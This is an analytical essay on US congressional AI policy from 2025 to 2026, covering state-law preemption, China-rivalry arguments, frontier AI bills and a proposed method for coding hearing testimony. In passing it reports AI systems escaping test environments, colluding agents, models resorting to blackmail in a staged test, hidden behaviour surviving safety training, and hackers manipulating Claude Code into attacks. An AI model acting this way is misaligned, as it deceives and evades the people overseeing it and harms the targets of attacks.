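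When the Select Committee on China discussed the ban five weeks later, none of its three witnesses endorsed it without federal rules to replace the state ones. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked all three whether state laws would hold America back. Mahnken wanted more details and said that the country should move forward responsibly. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, thought that 5,000 state bills would certainly slow America down in the race, but he wanted federal guardrails to accompany preemption. Clark also wanted a federal framework, and told Moulton that without one Congress should keep open the option of state action.

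Beall and Clark both argued that regulation could protect the industry's speed over a longer period. Beall said that a hands-off approach to nuclear power had led to an accident, then to heavy overregulation, and finally to the energy shortage that AI companies faced. This simplifies the history, because the federal government had licensed commercial reactors from the 1950s, long before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The general point holds without the example, though, because a serious AI accident could lead to harsher rules than Congress would write beforehand. Any estimate of how long regulation would delay the industry should therefore also account for the delay an accident would cause.

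#### The Senate vote

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Ted Cruz had tied the Senate's version to federal broadband money and had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium. She said Congress should not block state protections, particularly for children, before passing federal ones.

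Senators disliked preemption less than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. The vote does show that the argument about rivalry with China was not enough to pass a ban that offered nothing to replace the state laws. Blackburn's objection concerned children and technology companies, and she could make it without disputing what witnesses had said about China.

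### Preemption from late 2025 to late 2026

In November 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican leaders were circulating new preemption language. They considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed that bill without it. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order presented AI as a race with adversaries that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. It repeated the four-step argument in brief and also gave no estimate of the slowdown. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so the question went back to Congress.

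By June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan, who had opposed each other over the moratorium, were working on a bill together. It would override state laws for three years, rather than the moratorium's ten, and place federal obligations on developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

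The preemption of state law shrank further when the two sponsors introduced the bill, called the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the new text overrode state laws only on the catastrophic risks that the bill covered, and left states their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

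Resistance to preemption grew over the summer along with public alarm about AI. On 16 September ARI and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders about incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight. The coalition asked for binding federal standards and for states to be free to go further. The letter does not mention China. It describes America's AI companies as global leaders in innovation, but only to introduce the claim that they "cannot be trusted with setting the rules".

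*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, by 4 December, none of the three leading frontier AI bills would preempt stronger state laws. In 19 months, the proposals had gone from a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws to a federal minimum that states could exceed.

### Restrictions justified by rivalry

The 25 June hearing also produced many proposals for more regulation, most of them aimed at keeping American technology away from China. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips and report any they found had been diverted. Beall supported it, citing the estimate that smugglers had moved 100,000 chips into China in a year. He also wanted to revive the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through cloud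 services.

Step two of the argument for deregulation applies to these rules too, because they would also restrict American companies, above all Nvidia. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, was one of the few members to offer data on what a restriction had cost. His chart showed that Nvidia's revenue had reached new highs after the government imposed export controls that the company had warned would stunt its growth. The chart is good evidence that the controls did not ruin Nvidia, but it cannot show what the company would have earned without them, because demand for its chips was soaring everywhere. Still, supporters of the moratorium offered no comparable figures on state laws.

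Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar introduced a second bill that day, the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. Clark called the idea "eminently sensible", though he wanted to read the details. Krishnamoorthi cited DeepSeek's privacy policy as evidence for the bill. Under that policy, the company stores user data in China, but the policy does not apply to downloaded copies. Krishnamoorthi also used China to argue for state regulation. He praised an Illinois bill banning therapy chatbots and said America could leave "AI nightmares" to the Chinese Communist Party.

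Speakers also used evidence of a race with China to defend public spending. Torres said that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, against a little over 50 in the United States, and used the eightfold gap to defend tax credits for clean energy. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, cited the competition in opposing cuts at NIST, which faced losing up to a fifth of its staff. Clark, who had already asked for more federal testing of AI models, praised NIST's work on standards and measurement in his reply to Tokuda but did not directly oppose the cuts.

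Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2025 to make AI testing compulsory and put the Energy Department in charge of it. The department would also draft options for government oversight, up to nationalisation, if tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise. Biometric Update reported that the senators pressed ahead while the White House warned that heavy regulation could undermine competitiveness with China.

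Chip controls still had bipartisan support in 2026. The Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more oversight of chip sales to China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, lists Elizabeth Warren, a prominent liberal, and Tom Cotton, a hawkish conservative, among the bill's sponsors. Krishnamoorthi and Ami Bera, a California Democrat, went further with a House bill that would allow sales of advanced AI chips to China only if both the executive branch and Congress explicitly approved them (Office of Rep. Ami Bera, *Rep. Bera Introduces Legislation to Require Congressional Approval*).

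### Critics of the race argument

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that governments are sacrificing safety rules for a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security, none of which they will get. The title refers to a trap in which each country drops its rules because it fears the other will pull ahead, and both end up with more dangerous technology and no lasting advantage.

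On the first promise, Abiri writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and concludes that an advantage lasting months is not worth a permanent loss of safety. The percentages match figures in Stanford University's AI Index, which come from Chatbot Arena ratings. Like the claim that Google's Gemma 3 achieved 98 per cent of R1's performance, they are percentages of Elo scores, which mean very little. The gap did narrow, but Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023 suggests that Chinese companies match each American model fairly quickly, while American companies have so far kept producing better ones. America still has a lead, though it must keep renewing it, and the value of that lead depends on what a country can do with seven months.

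Abiri's second point is that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. The hearings offer some support for this, because even the business witnesses on 21 May asked for a single national framework. However, they wanted it to be light, and uniform rules can still be burdensome. Abiri's third point concerns security. He argues that deregulation would make it easier for adversaries to spread disinformation, for more people to build biological weapons, and eventually for companies to deploy systems that nobody can control. The argument from rivalry leaves out the safety evidence about these risks. Safety rules on American models can protect Americans even during a contest with China, because a terrorist could misuse an American model too.

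In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence that China's government is racing towards superintelligence to dominate the world, and that believing in such a race could help bring it about. He and Stephen Cave had similarly warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could lead developers to neglect safety, even if no race was under way.

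Mahnken's suspicion that Chinese officials were not discussing AI's risks was at best partly right. Since August 2023 China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms if the services could influence public opinion. DeepSeek grew under these rules. Much of the content the rules restrict is political, so they are not the safety standards that American campaigners want, but they show that a country can impose checks before release and still catch up in AI.

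Those who think the race is real have a good reply. Chinese AI could strengthen China's army, domestic surveillance and hackers even if Beijing has no secret plan for superintelligence and its leaders don't think in terms of a race. For that reason, Beall separated this ordinary great-power contest from the race to superintelligence. A lead of a few months could also matter much more if AI begins to speed up its own development, since the country in front might then pull further ahead. Policy can also extend a lead, as David Feith, a former National Security Council official, argued in June 2026. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) presents export controls as important to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages.

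This convincingly answers the claim that leads are worthless, but it supports chip controls better than deregulation, because controls slow China without removing any protection from Americans. Beall told LaHood that the relative speed of the two countries is what counts, so America could keep accelerating under federal rules while also slowing China down. Mahnken doubted that controls alone would be enough, since China would improve over time. Anyone who shares his doubt has more reason to worry about domestic rules, but would still need to estimate how much a particular rule would slow America down.

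### The frontier AI bills of 2026

In 2025 members of Congress often used the AI race as a reason to avoid guardrails, but by 2026 some were using it as a reason to legislate. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July 2026, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States the global leader in AI. His co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a safety incident from that week, in which an advanced American system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, she added that innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

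Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had concluded in June 2025 that America had to win the race to superintelligence, also proposed a safeguard. That July, he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

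Committees were busy, but little reached a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In October safety advocates objected that a leaked AI bill of Anthropic's would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said that it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). By early December Congress had three main proposals on frontier models:

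| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies, set binding safety standards, make developers liable for unintended actions of their models | AI incidents, public safety, infrastructure, national security |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Dangerous frontier development |
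| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Rely on independent evaluators, without binding federal safety standards | July version: catastrophic risk and American leadership |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

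Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer announced their outline for AI safety legislation almost entirely in terms of risk, and none of them mentioned China. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She lists national security among the things at stake, but the threat she describes comes from American companies' models, so she is making a safety argument. Beyer refers to recent incidents and experts' warnings. Maloy says that companies should show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use, and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards.

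Schiff's case for legislation also began with risk. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that developers were losing control of AI agents that colluded with each other, and compared Congress's inaction with its failure to regulate social media. But rivalry was the main reason he gave for another bill, which he and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had proposed in July to make it easier for companies to share information about foreign attempts to distil American models. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presents these attempts as attacks on national security by foreign adversaries. Schiff was matching his reasons to the problem, since distillation by Chinese companies is a problem of rivalry and losing control of an AI system is not.

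The administration had meanwhile moved towards oversight. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, and in August Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, led Schiff and three other senators in asking how the review worked. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Gillibrand's office, describes the government's responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI as haphazard. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law.

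The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on the subject of Johnson's question. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The idea has some support inside the industry. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. By limiting pace, the law would deliberately make the trade-off that Clark said he had not seen. The employees asked for an international effort, but the Act would bind only developers subject to American law. Its sponsors will therefore need the estimate that was missing in 2025, of how many months a given limit would delay them.

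## Testing whether safety evidence was displaced

Committees heard a great deal about China in 2025 and still heard about harm, so the hearings alone don't settle whether one kind of evidence pushed out the other. People who say that it did may mean any of three things:

- Witnesses cited fewer safety findings after DeepSeek released R1 than before.
- Safety findings made up a smaller share of all the findings witnesses cited.
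- Competitiveness evidence caused safety evidence to fall, whether in number or in share.

Only a fall with that cause is displacement in the strict sense.

### How the three claims come apart

In a hypothetical case, witnesses cite 60 findings in one year, 30 of them about safety, and 160 the next year, 40 of them about safety. The number of safety findings rises by a third, but their share falls from 50 to 25 per cent. These figures could be used to argue either that Congress heard more about safety or that safety was losing ground.

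Neither figure shows the cause. If witnesses would have cited 70 safety findings without DeepSeek, the turn to China displaced 30 of them, even though the number rose. If they would have cited 40 anyway, the competitiveness evidence displaced nothing. Nobody can observe how many they would have cited without DeepSeek, so a researcher has to estimate it from a comparison.

The share can also fall even if no witness changes what they cite. The next table splits the same invented totals between two kinds of hearing.

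| Invented example | Safety findings, first year | Safety findings, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings about harm | 27 of 30 (90 per cent) | 27 of 30 (90 per cent) |
| Hearings about China | 3 of 30 (10 per cent) | 13 of 130 (10 per cent) |
| All hearings | 30 of 60 (50 per cent) | 40 of 160 (25 per cent) |

Witnesses at each kind of hearing behaved the same way in both years, and the share halved because chairs held more hearings about China. Something like this may well have happened in 2025, when seven of the twelve main hearings had titles that mentioned China, DeepSeek or a contest for leadership. But this differs from the same witnesses ceasing to mention risks, and comparing a witness's earlier and later statements can detect only a change in what that witness cites.

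### A coding scheme

Measuring displacement would require counting the findings witnesses cited from 2023 to 2025. Leach's study of Blumenthal's series ends in September 2024 and contains no counts, and Thierer compares the mood of two hearings, one in May 2023 and one in May 2025. A count could start with four questions about each finding.

| Field | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whose AI system does the finding concern? | American, Chinese, both, none in particular |
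| Content | What does it show? | A harm or a national lead, and whether someone measured it or judged it |
| Producer | Who produced it? | The model's developer, a rival company, a government, a university or think tank, the press |
| Remedy | What did the witness want Congress to do about it? | Rules for developers, testing or research, limits on China, fewer rules, nothing |

The coder records a finding's content separately from the remedy the witness proposes, which shows when a witness has recast safety evidence as an argument about competition. If a witness uses a finding that an American model can cause harm to argue for limits on China, the coder records a safety finding with a remedy aimed at a rival.

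The scheme does not count opinions about policy as findings. It tallies members' citations separately, because a witness may not have chosen to raise the point. In May 2023, for instance, Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman had not mentioned it in his opening statement.

Some evidence will still be hard to code. At the May 2025 trade-secrets hearing, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that his laboratory checks whether models such as DeepSeek or Google's Gemini recommend escalation in foreign-policy scenarios. This is research on harm in both American and Chinese models, and Jensen used it to argue that independent groups should test AI. But he gave no results, so a coder would have to decide whether mentioning a study counts as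 citing a finding.

### Sam Altman in 2023 and 2025

Altman's change of position is the best-known sign that the debate had shifted. In May 2023 he told senators that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models. He suggested licences and compulsory tests for models above a certain level of capability, and he welcomed Blumenthal's idea of independent scorecards.

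Two years later, he said at Cruz's hearing on winning the AI race that it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing AI innovations. The R Street Institute also quotes him as saying that a patchwork of state laws would be "quite bad", because it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

The two positions are not exact opposites, because a rule requiring approval for AI in general would reach much further than Altman's licences, which would have applied only above a threshold. But OpenAI was building some of the most capable models in the world, so the system he suggested in 2023 would have required his own company to get approval.

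The evidence Altman cited changed less than his remedy, because he had cited little evidence of harm in 2023. His main finding that year was that GPT-4, after more than six months of testing, was more likely to refuse harmful requests than any other widely used model of similar ability. Under the coding scheme, this was OpenAI's measurement of its own model, and it favoured the company. His warnings were based on judgement. When asked for his biggest nightmare, he talked about jobs, and according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Gary Marcus then pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. The remarks quoted from 2025 are opinions about regulation and contain no findings.

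Altman changed his recommendation between his two appearances, but this is poor evidence that findings about China replaced findings about harm in his testimony. He had also told senators in 2023 that American leadership was "critical" because powerful AI must reflect democratic values, so he had raised the subject without DeepSeek to prompt him.

Commercial interest may help explain the change, along with the friendlier White House that Thierer mentions. A licence can protect a company that is well ahead, since rivals need one too, but delay hurts it more once competitors are close behind. Altman's position also suited the chair both times, since Blumenthal wanted rules and Cruz wanted fewer.

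### Anthropic in July 2023, June 2025 and December 2025

Anthropic sent a different person to each of three hearings. The table codes the main findings they cited.

| Witness | Finding | Whose model | Who produced it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, July 2023 | AI tools could fill in some steps towards a biological weapon, unreliably | American | Anthropic, with outside biosecurity experts | Safety tests for new models, a secure chip supply |
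| Jack Clark, June 2025 | Hidden behaviour can survive safety training | Anthropic's | Anthropic | Federal testing, export controls |
| Jack Clark, June 2025 | Models resort to blackmail in a staged test | American and Chinese | Anthropic | Federal testing, export controls |
| Jack Clark, June 2025 | DeepSeek's updated R1 refused 4 of 24 questions about biological weapons | Chinese, compared with Claude | Anthropic | Federal testing, export controls |
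| Tarun Chhabra, December 2025 | Hackers backed by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations | American | Anthropic | AI for cyber defence |
| Tarun Chhabra, December 2025 | Leading Chinese developers do not routinely publish safety tests | Chinese | METR, a research organisation | Voluntary standards shared with allies |
| Tarun Chhabra, December 2025 | The best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as China's | None | US officials' testimony | Tighter chip controls |

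In July 2023 Amodei focused his testimony on the danger from his own industry's models, but he also asked for a secure chip supply. Anthropic's interest in chips therefore predates DeepSeek's R1 by 18 months. The question is why chips took up so much more of the company's testimony in 2025.

Chhabra was Anthropic's head of national security and a former technology official on President Biden's National Security Council. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he asks senators to remember one point, that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most important factor America can control in keeping China behind.

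The 19 footnotes to his statement give a rough measure of its content. Nine support claims about energy, talent, chips or chipmaking machines. Two support claims about dangerous uses of AI or missing safeguards. The other eight cover topics such as Chinese law, Xi Jinping's speeches and Anthropic's valuation. Counting findings under the coding scheme, rather than footnotes, would give a similar result.

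The competitiveness evidence varied in quality. Chhabra cited an opinion article by a Republican congressman on China's dependence on foreign chips. For the gap in chip output, which he put at about a hundredfold, he cited June testimony to other committees by two Trump administration officials. He said that China had added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024, while in June Representative Torres had put the ratio at about eight. Both said China had added more than 400 gigawatts, so their American figures must have differed.

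#### The espionage case

Chhabra's most striking evidence was about an American model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude Code, its programming tool. It assessed that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had manipulated the tool into attacking technology companies, banks, manufacturers and government agencies. The AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Anthropic had unusual access to evidence because the attack ran through its own product, but outsiders had to rely on its account. Chhabra did not say how many of the roughly 30 targets the hackers had broken into.

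Chhabra presented the case as proof of the stakes of competition with China. A witness in 2023 could have used it to argue for mandatory testing of American models, since it shows that a publicly available product could do much of a hacking team's work. Both readings are reasonable because the attacker was a foreign state and the tool was American.

However, Chhabra's main remedy, chip controls, fits the case badly because they limit the models that Chinese companies can train, and these hackers used Claude. He also proposed restricting Chinese companies' access to American models. That is more relevant, but rules about company ownership are unlikely to stop hackers who hide their identity, and Anthropic had already barred direct use from China when these hackers used Claude. The response he linked to the case was better AI for defenders, which might help but would not stop the next attacker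 from misusing Claude.

#### Safety testing as a trade advantage

Chhabra recommended that the United States and its allies agree on voluntary standards for "trusted AI", under which developers would run safety tests on models before release and publish the results. In 2023 Amodei had asked for tests because new models might be dangerous. Chhabra's tests would reduce the same dangers, but he recommended them to the subcommittee partly to win foreign customers, since he expected the standards to make allied countries prefer "transparent American AI models".

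He observed that leading Chinese developers do not usually publish how they test for misalignment or prevent misuse, which is a fair criticism. As he partly acknowledged, this is weak evidence of what they do in private. And DeepSeek had published some safety tests three months earlier, in the journal version of its R1 paper.

#### Why December alone proves little

The Senate subcommittee had invited Chhabra to discuss China's challenge to American leadership. A statement about chips was the natural response, and he might have written much the same one if DeepSeek had never existed. Showing that safety evidence was displaced would require an earlier Anthropic statement on the same subject that contained more of it.

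Clark and Chhabra both represented Anthropic at Republican-chaired hearings about China after DeepSeek released R1, but Clark cited several safety tests and Chhabra mostly cited facts about energy and chips. If DeepSeek had driven safety evidence out of Anthropic's testimony, Clark should have cited less of it five months after R1's release. Their jobs may explain more of the difference, since Clark ran the company's policy work and cared about federal testing, while Chhabra worked on national security.

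### Helen Toner from 2024 to 2026

Toner's appearances allow a cleaner comparison because she worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) throughout and had no product to sell. She had the same job title in September 2024 and May 2025.

| Date | Finding | Whose model | Who produced it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Many staff at leading companies expect AI as capable as a human within 20 years, some within three | Future American models | Toner's contacts in the industry | Disclosure rules, preparation for stronger oversight |
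| September 2024 | AI executives and scientists think a catastrophe is a real possibility | Future models in general | The executives and scientists | Disclosure rules, audits |
| September 2024 | Developers have no reliable way to steer language models | Language models in general | Samuel Bowman, an AI researcher | Public funding for safety research |
| September 2024 | China is far from overtaking America | Chinese | Toner's own research | Regulate in spite of the rivalry |
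| May 2025 | Chief executives expect human-level AI within two to five years | American | The chief executives | Protect trade secrets, monitor development |
| May 2025 | Companies think their models may soon help people make biological weapons | American | The companies | Voluntary testing with the government |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek's founder calls computing power his biggest constraint | Chinese | DeepSeek | Keep and enforce export controls |
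| April 2026 | Companies warn that their systems might aid bioterrorists or escape human control | American | The companies | Disclosure rules |
| April 2026 | Chinese firms used more than 24,000 accounts to extract Claude's abilities | American model, Chinese users | Anthropic | Share information about threats |

#### September 2024

In her written testimony, Toner (2024) argued that the public did not realise how seriously AI companies took the prospect of human-level AI, or how dangerous some of their leaders thought it might be. She quoted Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something would go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". This is safety evidence, but it is expert judgement, like much of the evidence in Blumenthal's series.

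Toner brought up China only at the end. She wrote that the fear of losing leadership to China was a weaker argument against regulation than it seemed, given the state of China's AI industry and the rules Beijing already imposed on it. Later estimates that China lagged by six to eight months are compatible with her claim that it was not about to overtake America, though DeepSeek's release of V3 three months after she wrote makes it fair to ask whether she had underestimated China.

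#### May 2025

She changed the order for the trade-secrets hearing. She began with what she called two vital national-security interests, which were to protect the secrets of American AI companies and to understand what those companies were building. Her written statement, published as CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, makes the same two points. In 2024, disclosure had been her main remedy for the dangers of AI. She now argued that the government needed it for national security, and told members that it could coexist with secrecy because the information that most needed protecting overlapped little with the information that most needed sharing.

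Her opening remarks did not mention AI escaping human control, which had been one of her main concerns eight months earlier. This omission is the closest thing to displacement in her testimony. Length may partly explain it, since the earlier document was a six-page written statement and the later one was a speech of about five minutes.

Democrats brought back some of Toner's earlier argument through their questions. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, Hank Johnson asked whether she agreed that the prospect of ceding leadership to China ruled out "regulations of any kind". His wording closely follows a sentence in her 2024 statement, so his staff had probably read it. Toner replied that well-designed rules need not slow the industry and could help it, because consumers were wary of products that advertised their use of AI. She mentioned data on this but did not name the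 study.

Jamie Raskin then read out a list of the disclosures Toner had supported, which again matched her 2024 statement almost item by item. She corrected him on one, saying she would "not necessarily advocate" making companies disclose their training data, although in 2024 she had listed it first among the subjects for disclosure rules. The change is small but informative, because training data was the kind of trade secret that the hearing's chair, Darrell Issa, wanted to protect. Toner did not explain whether she had changed her mind or adapted her answer to the hearing's subject.

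She was also cautious about compelling companies. When Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether companies should have to cooperate with the government's security agencies and testers, she answered, "No, most likely not." Her 2024 statement had recommended compulsory audits for some AI systems, though that is a different proposal, and she told the House members that Congress could still write disclosure requirements into law. She had kept most of her earlier remedies but softened some.

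#### April 2026

Toner returned to the Senate Judiciary Committee for a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) adapted her May 2025 statement and added evidence on distillation. Anthropic had reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 accounts. Toner considered this strong evidence that distillation was happening, but wrote that public information did not show how much it had helped China, and that distillation was probably not the main reason Chinese companies kept up.

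She spent about three pages of her statement on what she called an aside about the need to see inside frontier AI companies. She discussed the risk that AI might escape human control and the fear that AI could speed up its own development out of sight, and she recommended protecting whistleblowers. She wrote that worries about trade secrets must not become an excuse for withholding information about risks. CSET's account of her testimony, which seems to describe the same hearing, quotes her as saying that there would be no benefit in staying ahead of China "at the expense of AI overrunning the entire planet".

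A witness can therefore bring detailed safety evidence to a hearing about China, but only by connecting it to the announced subject or calling it an aside. Toner managed this partly because her expertise covered both subjects, and a trade-secrets lawyer probably would not have presented the same evidence.

### Rival explanations

DeepSeek is only one of the things that changed between each pair of appearances.

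| Comparison | What stayed the same | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 and 2025 | Person, job, company, chamber | Committee, chair's party, subject, OpenAI's commercial position |
| Amodei, 2023, and Clark, 2025 | Company | Person, job, chamber, committee, chair's party, subject |
| Clark, June 2025, and Chhabra, December 2025 | Company, broad subject, chair's party | Person, job, chamber, committee |
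| Toner, 2024 and 2025 | Person, job, employer | Chamber, chair's party, subject |

The chair's party changed in every comparison that spans DeepSeek's release, so none of them can separate DeepSeek's effect from that of Republican control. But the national-security framing was already in use under Democrats. In September 2023, when they still ran the Senate, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on how advanced technology might threaten national security (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

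Altman's testimony may have changed because he moved from a committee that deals with courts and liability to one that deals with commerce. Toner testified before Judiciary subcommittees both times, one in each chamber, and her testimony still changed, so the committee's area of law cannot be the whole explanation.

The explanation that the invitation set the subject fits Toner's testimony best. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal announced the 2024 hearing in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* and promised that it would explore ways to protect consumers from the harms of AI. Issa opened the 2025 hearing by describing a conflict between disclosure and the protection of American innovation. Toner addressed the announced subject each time and connected her longer-standing concerns to it.

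Witnesses on the same panel answered the invitation differently, so it did not fully determine what they said. Jensen said that export controls had been "utterly" futile, while Toner thought they showed signs of being a huge success. John Villasenor, an engineering professor, rejected the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence and warned that a government file of companies' security measures would become a target list for spies. According to a summary of the hearing in the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2025), Jensen attributed DeepSeek's success largely to copying, while Toner insisted that its engineers had done meaningful work.

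**Jobs and company interests.** Anthropic's three witnesses had different jobs, and the company chose or agreed to send each of them. Anthropic also benefits when Congress limits Chinese competitors, although its ban on Chinese-owned customers cost it sales. Company interest could explain Altman's reversal, but not easily the change in Toner's emphasis, since she did not work for an AI company.

These explanations overlap. DeepSeek may have led a chair to choose China as the subject, and the subject then determined which witnesses were invited. If so, DeepSeek affected the evidence through the invitations, and a researcher who compared only hearings on the same subject would remove that effect and wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had none.

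### A design that could separate the causes

A proper test would start with every AI hearing from January 2023 to December 2025, because choosing only famous hearings would bias the result. The researcher would classify each hearing's subject from its notice before reading any testimony. Two people would then independently code the findings in the written statements, without seeing the witness's name or the date.

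They would need to check how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. If both coders label a quarter of findings as safety evidence, chance alone gives agreement of 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, or 62.5 per cent. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, takes the observed agreement *p*ₒ and the chance agreement *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

If the coders agreed on 85 per cent of findings, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.6. That is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance, and a sign that the definitions needed work.

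Because only the Senate changed hands in January 2025, comparing the two chambers offers a way to estimate the effect of its new majority. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the share of safety findings fell from 40 to 25 per cent in the House and from 60 to 30 per cent in the Senate. The Senate's fall was 15 points larger:

(30 − 60) − (25 − 40) = −15.

Those 15 points would be the estimated effect of the new majority, assuming the two chambers would otherwise have moved together. The other 15 points, common to both chambers, would still combine the effects of DeepSeek and the new president, which no comparison by date within the United States can separate.

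British committee hearings on AI might help separate the effect of DeepSeek from that of the change of government in Washington. Britain's governing party did not change in January 2025, but British politicians read the same headlines about DeepSeek. If safety evidence lost ground in the British hearings at about the same time, DeepSeek would become a more plausible cause. The comparison would be imperfect because Washington's new attitude also influenced debate in London.

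Comparing written and spoken testimony tests crowding out more directly. If competitiveness evidence displaces safety evidence from a witness's few minutes of speaking time, witnesses should leave more safety findings out of their spoken testimony after DeepSeek's release than before, even when their written statements contain as many. Clark, for example, filed his refusal counts in writing but did not mention them aloud. A single example from 2025 does not show whether such omissions had become more common.

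Comparing the same people over time would help separate changes in witnesses' views from changes in who was invited, but only Altman, Brad Smith and Toner appeared both in Blumenthal's series and at the main hearings of 2025. A study would have to include witnesses from many other committees, and probably companies and think tanks that sent different people to different hearings.

Even a complete count of testimony would miss witnesses whom committees considered but did not invite. This gap matters most if DeepSeek affected the hearings mainly by changing which subjects committees chose. The chairs' invitation letters and interviews with the staff who listed candidate witnesses could show whether a chair had planned a hearing on AI's risks before January 2025 and replaced it with one on China.
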